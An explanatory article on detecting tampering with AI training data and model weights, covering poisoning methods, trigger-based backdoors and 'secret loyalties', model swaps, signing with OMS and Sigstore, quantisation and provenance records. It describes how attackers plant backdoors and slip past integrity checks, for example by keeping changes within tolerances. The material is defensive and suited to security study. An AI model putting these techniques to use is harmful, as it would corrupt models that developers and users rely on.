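# How security teams detect tampering with AI training data and model weights

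## What can be altered, and who is meant to notice

Tampering with an AI system means making a deliberate, unauthorised change to the data it learns from, its weights, or the files that govern how it behaves. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A training program sets them by showing the model many examples and adjusting the numbers until the outputs come close to what the examples call for. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can read them the way an engineer reads code. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), compares a model to a program that resists reverse engineering, because testers learn what it does by trying inputs and can try only a small fraction of the possible ones.

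Security specialists treat tampering as a problem of integrity, the property of being free from unauthorised change. Integrity is traditionally grouped with two other goals, confidentiality (keeping information secret) and availability (keeping the service running). Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden changes to advanced models, that integrity is the neglected goal. Companies already guard availability because outages cost money, and confidentiality has a detailed framework for defending weights against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity.

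### From the first web page to the running service

An imaginary company building a coding assistant starts by collecting text and code from the public web, where anyone can publish a code repository or edit a wiki page. Data poisoning, which means placing or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants, can therefore start before the company has collected any data.

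*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, describes two cheap ways to poison training data. The first, "split-view poisoning", works on large datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. Some of those addresses are on domains whose owners have let them lapse, and whoever buys such a domain controls what later downloaders receive from it. Buying enough of a dataset to poison it effectively often costs about $1,000, and in some cases $60. The second, "frontrunning", takes advantage of the snapshots Wikipedia publishes twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before a snapshot, when volunteers are unlikely to revert the change in time. The agencies cite an analysis that estimated up to 6.5% of Wikipedia is vulnerable to this.

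Next the company cleans, filters and labels the data it has collected. Data engineers, human labellers and the automated jobs that delete duplicates or convert formats all have write access at this step. A labeller can mislabel data on purpose, and an attacker can swap the filter for a less accurate one or corrupt its training data. Chaudhuri and colleagues described poor record-keeping at this step in 2024. Engineers cleaned, copied and extended datasets, often without giving the result a new version number. An investigator may therefore have no definite earlier version to compare with the current one.

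Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from the bulk of the collected material. In post-training, it learns from a smaller set of worked examples and from people's ratings of its answers. An outsider can poison pre-training data but cannot control whether the poison survives the filters. Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker generally needs an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that pass them. But if the company trains on its users' feedback, outsiders can coax bad answers out of the model and give them a thumbs-up. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet post-training data less carefully than web data, though they have not measured this.

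During a training run, the system saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. The researchers and engineers who run the training can modify almost everything involved, including the code, the settings and the checkpoints. Many training libraries let them feed new data or code into a run in progress, because restarting is so expensive. Tampering can also come through the software libraries, where a flaw or backdoor can affect every model they process. If the company started from another developer's pre-trained model, it also inherits any changes that developer made or failed to notice.

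The weights are also supposed to change at every step, so there is no fixed reference to check them against during training. In principle, the company could save the weights, random seeds and batch of data at each step and let an auditor replay the run. But Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a major bottleneck, and training does not normally give identical results twice. Crude interference, such as adding random noise to the weights, can be detected because the model's error jumps above the values logged at earlier checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it.

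At the end, the company stores a model artefact, which consists of the weights and the files shipped with them. These files include the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), the configuration, the chat template (which lays out a conversation in the form the model expects) and the documentation. Engineers with access to the storage can replace any part of the artefact. Some file formats can also carry program code that runs when a user loads the model. Before release, engineers often quantise the weights, rounding them to less precise numbers so that the model runs faster. This changes the file, so a mismatch with the original is not evidence of tampering. Only provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it, links the quantised file to the original.

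The company may then publish the model on a model hub, a site from which others download models. The holder of the publishing account can change the files there, and so can an intruder who takes over the account or the hub. Finally, operations staff load the model onto servers and add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message. Anyone who can edit that prompt can change the behaviour of the whole service without changing the weights. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration.

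### Corruption, drift and theft

The usual test for whether a file has changed is a hash, a short fixed-length value computed from the file that changes if any bit of the file does. A failing disk can also flip a bit in a weight file, so a changed hash doesn't prove tampering. The engineer has to look elsewhere, usually in the access logs, to find out who or what changed the file.

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in its performance, without any tampering. NSA's rule of thumb is that slow and gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This helps teams decide what to look at first, but it is weak evidence. The same guidance lists, among the causes of drift, an upstream supplier switching a field from miles to kilometres, which would produce an abrupt change. An attacker who knows the rule can also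 make changes slowly.

Someone who steals model weights by copying them breaches confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged, so every integrity check still passes. Security teams look for signs of theft in records of who read the file and where the traffic went. To detect tampering, they examine the file itself and records of who wrote to it. An intruder can do both in one break-in, so a team that finds evidence of copying has good reason to check for changes as well.

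### Changed since approval, or unsound when approved

Security teams have to establish both whether training data or model weights have changed since someone approved them and whether they were sound at the time. These questions call for different evidence, and people can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to both.

Suppose an attacker publishes a few hundred doctored code files in March, which experimenters have found is enough to plant a backdoor. The company's crawler collects them in April. In May a data engineer computes a hash of every file in the dataset, lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, and adds a digital signature, a value showing that the holder of a particular key or identity approved the manifest. From then on the company checks the dataset against the manifest before every training run. Every check correctly passes because nobody has changed the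 files since May. But the poisoned files were already in the dataset when the engineer signed the manifest, so they count as approved.

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries issued the guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* in March 2026. It contains the same caution that checksums, hashes and signatures verify data against its source but do not cover changes made before publication. ETSI's standard requires developers to document where public training data came from and how they obtained it, because they are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

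Only one of the two web attacks changes data after someone has approved it. If a dataset's curator recorded a hash for each image when listing it, a downloader can detect that the new owner of a lapsed domain has replaced the picture. The frontrun Wikipedia edit is already in the snapshot when Wikipedia first publishes it, so the snapshot will match its hash even though it contains the false text. When a crawler gathers pages from across the web, nobody has approved an earlier version to compare them with.

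The filtered dataset, the checkpoint, the quantised copy and the deployed service are each approved and hashed separately. A model trained on the May dataset therefore starts with its own hash and no recorded mismatches.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks on integrity by what the attacker wants. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, from subversion, which makes a model serve the attacker. They expect sabotage to be fairly easy to detect because developers measure a model's performance on a broad range of ordinary tasks, usually at many checkpoints, and a general loss of ability lowers those scores.

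A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a date or a context. If the trigger is a random string of letters, no test suite will contain it by chance, and a model with the backdoor can score the same as one without it. An attacker can make discovery even less likely by requiring two triggers at once. In one of Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical cases, a coding model inserts flaws only when it sees signs of an American codebase together with the name of a particular company or agency, a combination the developer would have no reason to test.

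Some subversion is easier to detect. Anyone who asks a model enough questions on sensitive topics can find a consistent political slant, and Banerjee and Aarne rank this kind of subversion as the least worrying. They rank "secret loyalties" as the most worrying, where a model works towards the attacker's goals across many situations without needing a trigger. They judged that current models lacked the abilities for this but might gain them in the near future.

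Detection therefore depends on whether the bad behaviour appears on the inputs that testers use, so some sabotage could also go unnoticed. NCSC-NZ lists "targeted poisoning", which can degrade a model on specific categories of data. If no benchmark covers the affected category, no score will fall. Testers may also mistake a mild, general loss of performance for a disappointing training run, particularly in a new model with no untampered version to compare it with.

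Standards bodies draw a similar distinction but use different terms, which can be confusing. In its taxonomy of attacks on predictive systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "integrity violation" for attacks that make a model's predictions serve the adversary's purpose, and places poisoning that disrupts reliable service under "availability breakdown". Banerjee and Aarne count both as attacks on integrity.

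### Who can see what

No single team sees the whole path from web page to running service. ETSI divides responsibility among developers, system operators and "data custodians", who control the data's permissions and integrity. It allows one organisation to hold several of these roles. Large AI companies divide the work further among their own teams.

Platform security engineers run the storage, accounts and signing keys. They can see who wrote to a file, when, and whether it still matches its approved hash, so they are the natural people to catch a model swap. But a poisoned training example that arrives through the normal pipeline under valid credentials looks to them like any other upload.

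The monitoring and incident-response team watches events across systems and over time. It uses anomaly monitoring, which means comparing activity, data or model behaviour with a baseline and investigating departures from it. The team can connect an odd login with a new checkpoint the next day and a run of user complaints a month later, a link that people who look after only one of those systems would miss. But it often cannot tell whether a strange output comes from the weights, the system prompt or a change in what users are asking.

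Data engineers see the examples as readable text, which is no longer possible once training has turned them into weights. Their difficulty is the volume of data. A filter that does well in a trial can be useless on trillions of words if its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, means throwing away too much good data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the filters among separate teams to keep any one insider from understanding all of them. They concede that this may produce worse filters and leaves a very few people with an understanding of the whole system.

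Machine-learning researchers are the people most likely to recognise that a model has learned something it should not have. They have its error curves and earlier checkpoints, and they can study its internal activity (white-box access) as well as its answers (black-box access). But they also have hands-on access to the training pipeline, the data and the weights, so a company that relies on them alone is relying on the most likely insider attackers to report their own tampering.

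Red teams attack the system with permission. Because they planted the poison or altered the checkpoint themselves, they can count how often the defenders miss it. A serious attack usually means breaking into the infrastructure and then exploiting the training process, and few teams can do both. Banerjee and Aarne think traditional red teams are good at breaking in but typically lack expertise in attacking models, while machine-learning specialists may lack the tradecraft of a national intelligence service. They propose separate exercises, with the model specialists starting from an assumed level of access. An attack that only poisons public data requires no break-in, but they are unsure how anyone would rehearse it for pre-training, where a successful test could ruin a very expensive run.

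Outside auditors are independent of the company, which matters most when the suspect is senior. An executive may have the authority to override a security control and a plausible business reason for unusual access, and employees are badly placed to challenge either. How much auditors can find depends on the access the company gives them. With black-box access they can send prompts and read replies, which Banerjee and Aarne consider unlikely to expose even a basic backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne want auditors to examine the weights and, where possible, the training data too, so the company would have to share the two things it guards most closely.

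## What hashes and signatures prove

Hashes and signatures can show only whether a file has changed since someone approved it. They give unusually strong evidence of this because cryptographers can estimate how much computation a forgery would take.

### How hard it is to forge a hash

SHA-256, a hash function that model-signing tools commonly use, turns a file into 256 bits, which engineers usually write as 64 letters and digits. There are more possible files than 256-bit values, so some different files must have the same hash. The hash offers protection because such files are hard to find. *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, a NIST guideline (Dang, 2012), measures this difficulty in bits. A hash function has N bits of strength if breaking it takes about 2^N operations.

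An attacker who wants to replace approved weights without changing their hash needs a different file with the same hash. A hash function that makes finding one infeasible has second-preimage resistance. With a 256-bit hash, each altered file has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching, so the attacker should expect to try about 2^256 files. SHA-256 is a little weaker for long files because it processes them in 512-bit blocks, and an attacker can try to match any of the intermediate values. NIST's *Hash Functions* gives the strength in bits as 256 minus log2(file length in bits / 512). This is about 228 bits for a 20 GB file and 225 bits for a 140 GB file, and the reduction makes no practical difference.

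An insider who can choose both files could prepare a clean model and a backdoored one with the same hash, submit the clean one for approval and swap in the other later. Collision resistance makes such a pair infeasible to find. It is weaker than resistance to matching an existing file, because each new hash can match any earlier one. Among n files there are about n²/2 pairs, so a match becomes likely at around 2^128 files. An attacker computing a billion billion hashes a second would still need about ten trillion years to reach that number. Signatures need both properties, so Dang rates a hash function for signing by its collision resistance, the weaker one.

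These strengths are expected but unproven. Cryptographers once expected SHA-1, an older function, to provide 80 bits of collision resistance, until published attacks lowered that figure. NIST stopped allowing SHA-1 for digital signatures at the end of 2013. NIST's current figures show no comparable attack on SHA-256, so security teams face much more likely threats than a forged hash.

### When the attacker can replace the hash too

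If a publisher stores a model's hash in the same folder as the model, a user can detect a broken download or a failing disk. But an attacker who can write to that folder can replace the weights, run the same public hash function on the new file, and save the result over the old hash, so the check still passes. To detect this, the defender has to keep the approved hash where the attacker cannot write, or attach something to it that the attacker cannot compute.

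*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026), a small Python library for saving and checking models, offers HMAC, which mixes a secret key into the hash. Nobody without the key can produce a valid value. But checking a value requires the same key, so anyone who can check values can also forge them. A digital signature uses two related keys instead. The signer keeps a private key that produces signatures, and everyone else gets a public key that can only check them.

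### A 140 GB example

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) reports that Hugging Face, a large model hub, recommends splitting weights into files of around 20 GB. The publisher in this example therefore ships seven weight files, plus a tokenizer, a configuration file, a chat template and a documentation page.

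An engineer hashes all eleven files and writes a manifest of about a kilobyte that lists each file name with its hash. The engineer then signs the manifest, which is much quicker than signing the whole model and gives the same protection, because changing a file changes its hash.

Now someone flips one bit in the fourth weight file, changing one of the 70 billion weights. The table shows part of the next check. The hashes are invented and shortened to their first and last four characters.

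| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, file 3 of 7 | 71d0…e4a9 | 71d0…e4a9 |
| Weights, file 4 of 7 | c85f…02b6 | 1e97…d43c |
| Weights, file 5 of 7 | 0a3b…96f1 | 0a3b…96f1 |
| Chat template | 5d62…7b18 | 5d62…7b18 |

A hash mismatch identifies which file changed, but not which weights changed or how much the change matters. If an attacker alters a file and updates its hash in the manifest, the manifest's signature will fail verification, and the attacker cannot create a valid new one without the private key.

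The check has to read all 140 GB. Dhekne measured a hashing speed of about 310 MiB a second in one test environment. At that speed, hashing the weight files one after another takes a little over seven minutes. With seven processor cores and a fast enough disk, it would take about one minute.

Disk speed limits how fast files can be hashed on slower storage. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) timed the download of a 140 GB artefact to a cloud machine with a 125 MiB-per-second disk. The download took 37 minutes, and hashing the artefact in a separate pass afterwards took about 20 more. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time, because the processor could easily keep up with the download.

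Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, argue that ordinary processors are too slow for companies that check dozens of model variants a day. They propose hashing on GPUs, the chips that run the models. Kliukovkin's result suggests a simpler way to save time for anyone already downloading the model. It doesn't help with rechecking files on disk, where the GPU approach may be more useful.

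### OpenSSF Model Signing, step by step

Until recently, model hubs had no standard way to do this. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on the public hubs indicates whether an uploaded model matches the one its developers trained. Their solution is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a free tool and file format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the signature is stored in a separate file alongside the model, so publishers don't have to repackage anything.

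1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder and writes the manifest in a standard format called an in-toto statement.
2. It signs the manifest and puts the manifest and signature together in one "envelope".
3. It adds whatever a stranger needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate, which is a signed statement of whom a key belongs to. The resulting file is a "Sigstore bundle", even when the signer has not used the Sigstore service.
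4. The recipient's program checks the signature and the signer, hashes the model files again and compares the results with the manifest.

If each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine this year's signed weights with last year's signed chat template, and every file would pass verification. Signing the manifest as a whole prevents this.

The signer can choose a plain key pair, a self-signed certificate or a certificate from a company's own certificate authority. With any of these, someone has to guard a private key, possibly for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes that need. The signer logs in through an existing account, for example at GitHub, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate tying a fresh key to that account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signing in Rekor, a public log, and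 the signing program puts the log entry and its timestamp in the bundle, so people can still check the signature after the certificate expires. An automated training job can sign the same way under its own identity.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the public log as a defence against a rogue insider, who could not release a model in the company's name without leaving an entry. This helps only if someone at the company watches the log. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that the log records who signed a file but not which registry delivered it. If a publisher uploads one signed model to two registries, the signatures are identical.

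In a demonstration, Red Hat engineers signed a small IBM model, verified it, deleted its configuration file and ran the check again. The second check failed with the error "Signature mismatch". Verification required the signer's email address and login provider.

Users must name the expected signer when they check a model's signature, and Sigstore lists leaving the name out as a common mistake. If users don't name a signer, an attacker can alter a model, sign it with their own account and pass the check. Users also need to get the name from a reliable source. The 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration used an altered model published under a misspelling of the real developer's name, and an account with a misspelt name can still produce valid signatures.

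### Signing claims about a model

In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, proposes that companies sign statements about how they made a model, which inputs they used, and properties such as its benchmark score, as well as file hashes. A customer's software could then enforce rules automatically, such as rejecting any model whose signed record lists an untrusted dataset. Because signing tools and record-keeping vary so much, CoSAI expects companies to start with file signatures, then link each derived model to its parents, and later add detailed claims.

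A signature on such a claim proves who made it, but not that it is true. CoSAI accepts this and expects customers to stop trusting signers they catch making false claims. That seems workable for a benchmark score, which a customer can retest. It works much less well for a claim about training data, because few customers could check it. The rest would have to rely on the signer's honesty and the quality of the signer's records.

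CoSAI recommends signing model weights as soon as the training job has produced them, and again at publication. If a developer signs only at publication, an insider can alter the weights after training, and the signature will cover the altered version.

CoSAI also claims that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. This is true if customers check signatures properly, but Kliukovkin points out that whoever controls the storage can still supply an older version with a valid signature, perhaps one with a flaw that the developer has since fixed. His proposed check therefore covers the model's name and, where available, its version, as well as the signer. His design doesn't settle how to make sure that a version is recent enough.

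Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata, which developers of open models often treat as ordinary code for users to edit. Signing only the weights did not stop the attack, but the paper concludes that it becomes impossible if the publisher signs the entire release and the user verifies all of it when running the model.

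### Where to check, and what can happen afterwards

A hub can check signatures when publishers upload models and reject incomplete or suspicious ones. But users who rely on that check are trusting the hub. CoSAI advises them to run their own check right after downloading and, ideally, again just before loading the weights into memory.

The check has to come before loading because some model formats can run code as they load. Dhekne's library checks the model before loading it. It also records the versions of selected software packages when it saves a model and compares them later, because the software environment can change while the model stays the same.

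Choosing when to check a model is harder in a large service. Kliukovkin studied KServe, an open-source platform for running models on clusters of servers. Operators can set up checks that run when the cluster admits a new job. But a KServe job that uses ordinary cloud storage downloads its model after admission, so the check can approve only the model's address. Whoever controls the storage can still change the model that the job downloads from that address.

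Kliukovkin proposes putting the check in the component that downloads the model. If the check fails for any reason, the job should not start. A missing signature has to count as a failure, since an attacker who controls the storage could delete it. Deleting it would then stop the service from starting, but Kliukovkin considers that better than running an unverified model. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

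An attacker can also alter files between the check and their use. In Kliukovkin's design, the verified files sit on a disk volume that other programs in the same job may be able to reach, so a compromised helper program could change them. If the model server crashes and restarts by itself, it loads the files again without a new check. Making the volume read-only for the model server helps, but it doesn't stop the other programs from writing to it.

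Spoczynski and Melara address a later risk, that weights could be altered after the processor has checked them, while it is sending them to the GPU. They propose hashing the weights on the GPU, inside a protected environment that can produce hardware attestation, a statement signed by the chip about what it has loaded. Their 2025 paper lists GPU hashing as available but leaves the attestation to future Intel hardware.

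### Quantised and fine-tuned copies

Quantising a model changes its weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The quantised copy needs a new signature, usually from someone who works for neither the developer nor the user. Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this signature proves who published the copy but not that it came from the signed original, because a dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored copy. To confirm where the copy came from, a checker has to repeat the quantisation and get exactly the same bytes.

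Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained model files, none recorded everything a checker would need. In 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, and only the record of the software environment was missing. GGUF has no field for that record. The documentation for 19 models gave the version of the quantisation software, but none gave the compiler or the type of processor.

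A checker can sometimes work out the missing details, so the result is less bad than it sounds. Liu and Tsai took four repositories with fuller documentation and tried to rebuild eight quantised files. Using the documentation alone, they matched only one. They then copied the precision settings for each part of the model from the published files and controlled a compiler option that affects rounding. With these changes, they matched seven files on x86 processors and five on arm64 processors. Publishers could probably make many more copies checkable by recording a few more details.

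If the checker accepts small differences instead of requiring an exact match, a forger can make changes small enough to pass. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, Liu and Tsai found that someone could change up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 3 million, by one rounding step each without standing out from ordinary variation between computers. A targeted edit to one part of the model evaded their statistical test.

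Even an exact match does not prove that a quantised model is safe, because an attacker can design full-precision weights that turn malicious only after quantisation. An honest publisher who quantises those weights will produce a malicious copy, and a checker who repeats the process will get the same one.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, also produces new weights that need a new signature. OpenSSF recommends verifying the parent model before fine-tuning it. CoSAI proposes that whoever fine-tunes the model include the verified information about the parent in the new model's signed record, so that later users can trace the model back to those it was built from.

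Some developers leave the original weights unchanged and add a small file of adjustments, called an adapter. The weights and the adapter can each have a valid signature even if nobody has approved using them together. Spoczynski and Melara argue that a check should cover the pair. They also propose hashing a model as a tree, with separate hashes for its parts and further hashes that combine them. After a change to one layer, an engineer recomputes only that layer's hash and the hashes above it in the tree.

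### Models in training

A hash of the live weights is out of date after the next training step, but the training team can hash a saved checkpoint because it should not change. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints and provenance checks at each stage the most promising defence against model swaps. The training job would sign each checkpoint when saving it and verify the signature before resuming from it, so a swapped-in model would fail the check.

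Signing a checkpoint protects it only while it is in storage. If an intruder changes the weights in memory just before the job saves them, the job will sign the changed weights. An auditor would have to replay the training steps since the previous checkpoint to detect that.

Repeating the whole run would take about as much computing as the original training. Auditors could repeat a random sample of the intervals between checkpoints, but a single swap breaks the sequence in only one interval. If they repeat 50 out of 1,000 intervals, they have a 5% chance of including that one. If the attacker has interfered in ten intervals, the chance of including at least one of them rises to about 40%. A thousand checkpoints of a 140 GB model would also take up 140 TB, and resuming training usually requires saved data besides the weights.

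The replay also has to give identical results, which training does not normally do. Even quantisation, a much simpler process, can be hard to repeat exactly. Liu and Tsai got identical results whenever they used the same program on the same machine, but with standard settings, three of the four quantised formats they tried differed between two types of processor. When they recomputed the calibration statistics for one model, none of the 186 sets exactly matched the published values, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. If an auditor allows for small differences, an attacker can keep the changes within that allowance, as with quantised copies.

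### Models behind a service

The user of a hosted model has no files to hash. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that advertise one model and run another, deliberately or by mistake. The substitute might be a smaller model, a quantised or fine-tuned version, or a different model altogether. An audit by Gao and colleagues, cited in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), suggests that this happens. A third of the tested services offering Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, deviated from the reference weights.

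An auditor can test for this by sending the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, then comparing the overall pattern of answers. Comparing individual answers doesn't work, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Repeated testing also makes false alarms a problem. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a team that tests hourly will get a false alarm about every four days.

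*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that a good test should need few queries and work even when the provider tries to evade it. Provider cooperation would make testing easier, but *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see only what the user sees. Researchers developed these tests mainly to catch providers substituting one model for another, and a backdoored copy that behaves normally on the auditor's prompts would pass them.

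The provider can do better by hashing the weight files on its servers at regular intervals. At Dhekne's hashing speed, checking 140 GB every hour would use about 12% of one processor core's time on each server. These checks still cover only the files on disk. The weights in the GPU's memory could differ, and confirming them would require the kind of hardware attestation that Spoczynski and Melara describe.

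### What a valid signature leaves open

A model with a valid signature may still be unsafe to run, because an attacker may have deceived the signer, as with the coding-assistant company's poisoned May dataset. Spoczynski and Melara note that there is still no efficient way to tie records of training data to the finished model, so checks on the model alone may miss data poisoning.

A thief may also have the key. Sigstore reduces this risk because it leaves no long-term key to steal. But a thief who takes over the signer's login account can request a new certificate and sign whatever they like. The public log will record the extra signing, but the account's owner has to check the log to notice it.

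An authorised engineer can get a poisoned model properly signed without stealing anything, by poisoning the weights before the training job signs them. CoSAI argues that to hide their involvement, attackers would have to compromise several parties, such as the system that builds the model and the one that issues certificates. This should make an outsider's work harder, but it may do less against a senior executive who can override the controls on both systems.

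Often nobody checks the signatures. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* acknowledges that signing software does not make the supply chain more secure if nobody verifies the signatures.

Signing is most useful for narrowing the search when something goes wrong. Suppose users report that the coding assistant inserts security flaws whenever it sees a particular company's name. The developer has signed manifests for the dataset, the final checkpoint, the quantised copy and the deployed files. If the files on the servers don't match the deployed version's manifest, somebody changed them after approval, and investigators can start with the access logs from the approval date onward. If every file matches, they can largely rule out changes on the hub, in transit or on the servers' disks, and concentrate on the data, the training process, the conversion steps and the people who approved each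 stage.

Each version's signature identifies the account or automated job that signed it, which may not identify a person, and the Sigstore log shows when it was signed. If an automated build system signed the file, Sigstore can also link it to its source code, build instructions and build logs. If the signer was a training job, investigators still have to find out who could change what that job did.

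## Records of where training data came from

When every signed file matches its manifest and the model still misbehaves, investigators have to find out what data it was trained on. They can't determine this from the weights, so they need provenance records made as the data was collected. Details that seem minor at the time, such as which version of a filter ran on a particular day, can matter a lot.

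### What a usable record contains

The record for a single web page starts with its exact address, the time of the download and a hash of the downloaded bytes. The time matters because the content at an address can change within a week. The record also needs the licence terms from that day, because a company will use the same records to remove material over copyright as to remove poisoned data. Each filter and transformation then gets its own entry, which lists its settings, the version of the code, the hash of the data before and after, and the person or automated job that ran it. The last entry names whoever approved the finished dataset.

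A filter's version number can stay the same after someone swaps the program behind it, so the record should also include a hash of the filter's code and weights. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest canary tests, in which engineers plant malicious samples that the filter should catch. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filter, and a log entry showing that it ran is weak evidence that it removed malicious data.

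Real catalogues can hold less than this. Chaudhuri and colleagues list eleven fields that Google recorded for each dataset in 2024, including an owner, a location, a globally unique version identifier and a SHA-256 hash. There was no separate field for the licence or the approver, though the documentation may have covered them. Google's data-loading software could use the version identifiers to link each later job to the exact copy it had read. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend saving transformed data as a new dataset, with its own record and a link to the original, so that nobody overwrites the version an investigator will want.

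### One file's route into a model

The imaginary company with the coding assistant downloaded several hundred doctored code files in April. The table traces one of these files, using invented dates, numbers and hashes.

| Step | What the company records | Hash afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Download, 9 April | Repository address and revision, time, stated licence, crawler version | a41c…90d2 |
| Conversion to plain text | Converter version and settings, hash of the input | 77e0…1b3f |
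| Licence and quality filters | Filter versions, the file's scores, decision to keep it | 77e0…1b3f |
| Removal of duplicates | Addresses of two identical copies that the job deleted | 77e0…1b3f |
| Approval, 14 May | Dataset version 12, name of the engineer, signed manifest | 77e0…1b3f |
| Packing for training | Tokenizer version, storage file 831, position within it | 5c09…ee71 (whole storage file) |
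| Training run 57 | Dataset version, training code version, random seed, batch 212,400 | none |

Converting a file changes its hash, so the record of the conversion has to include both the old hash and the new one. Otherwise, the company can't trace the file back past the conversion. Records of duplicates are easy to leave out. If the company keeps only the address of the surviving copy, it can't tell later that the same file appeared under three accounts, which may be the best clue to the attacker's identity.

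Packing cuts the text into tokens and joins it to many other texts in one long sequence. The document is then no longer a separate file and can be traced only by its recorded position. The training software then shuffles the data using the random seed. The record should include the order because, as C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* notes, an attacker can poison a model by changing the order of its training data. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching signed histories to files, designed first for photos and video.

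### Tracing backwards

In September, users report that mentioning one company's name makes the assistant insert security flaws into code. Investigators confirm that the deployed files match their manifest, then follow the manifest to the final checkpoint and the checkpoint's record to training run 57, which used version 12 of the dataset. They search that version for the company's name and find 240 files in which it appears next to insecure code. The download records show that the files came from nine accounts, all less than a month old when the crawler visited.

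The investigators then search forwards from those 240 files for every dataset that contains them or anything made from them. They find version 13 and a small fine-tuning set for another model. The company had also trained a third model to imitate the answers of the model from run 57. None of the files were in the third model's training data, so investigators would find it only through a record of which model it was trained to imitate.

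Rejected files are worth recording too. If the quality filter dropped three doctored files in April, a team investigating the attack later can find early samples of it in the filter's log.

This trace worked because the users had supplied the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne treat it as an open problem whether defenders who know the bad behaviour can reliably find the examples that taught it. Without a lead like the trigger, the records list every file the model saw but don't show which ones mattered. They also can't show which of the models trained on those files learned the backdoor. But they do narrow down which models to test, and testing three or four is much easier than testing every model the company owns.

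### Collecting records while the work goes on

Google's engineers found it hard to add provenance to existing training systems, and Chaudhuri and colleagues say provenance is often an afterthought. Much of the difficulty arises because researchers train models in improvised steps across several systems, with no central script that lists every step.

A company can build logging into the software libraries that load data and save checkpoints, but any program that bypasses those libraries goes unrecorded. Low-level storage logs record every time a program opens a file, though engineers then struggle to work out which dataset or model each file belonged to. Chaudhuri and colleagues would ideally run each job in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks access to anything the job has not declared in advance and records the rest. This gives the best evidence of the three because an undeclared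 read fails instead of just being logged, but it requires management to make every team use the sandbox.

They consider provenance records useful against tampering only if a trusted system generates them in isolation while the job runs and signs them. An honest engineer who writes up the steps a month later may get them wrong, and an insider can record steps that never happened.

### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

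Some well-known image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, for reasons of cost, privacy or copyright. Each user downloads the images from the original sites. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion captioned images, which would take up several hundred terabytes.

Split-view poisoning is possible because the list stays fixed while the sites change. The buyer of a lapsed domain does not need to know when a download will happen, because every later download will fetch the new pictures. The buyer cannot alter the captions, because they are stored in the list.

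Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of this was possible. They looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. Then they checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, left out those that speculators already owned, and calculated how many images someone could control by buying $1,000 worth of domains. The table gives their results for seven datasets.

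| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
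| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

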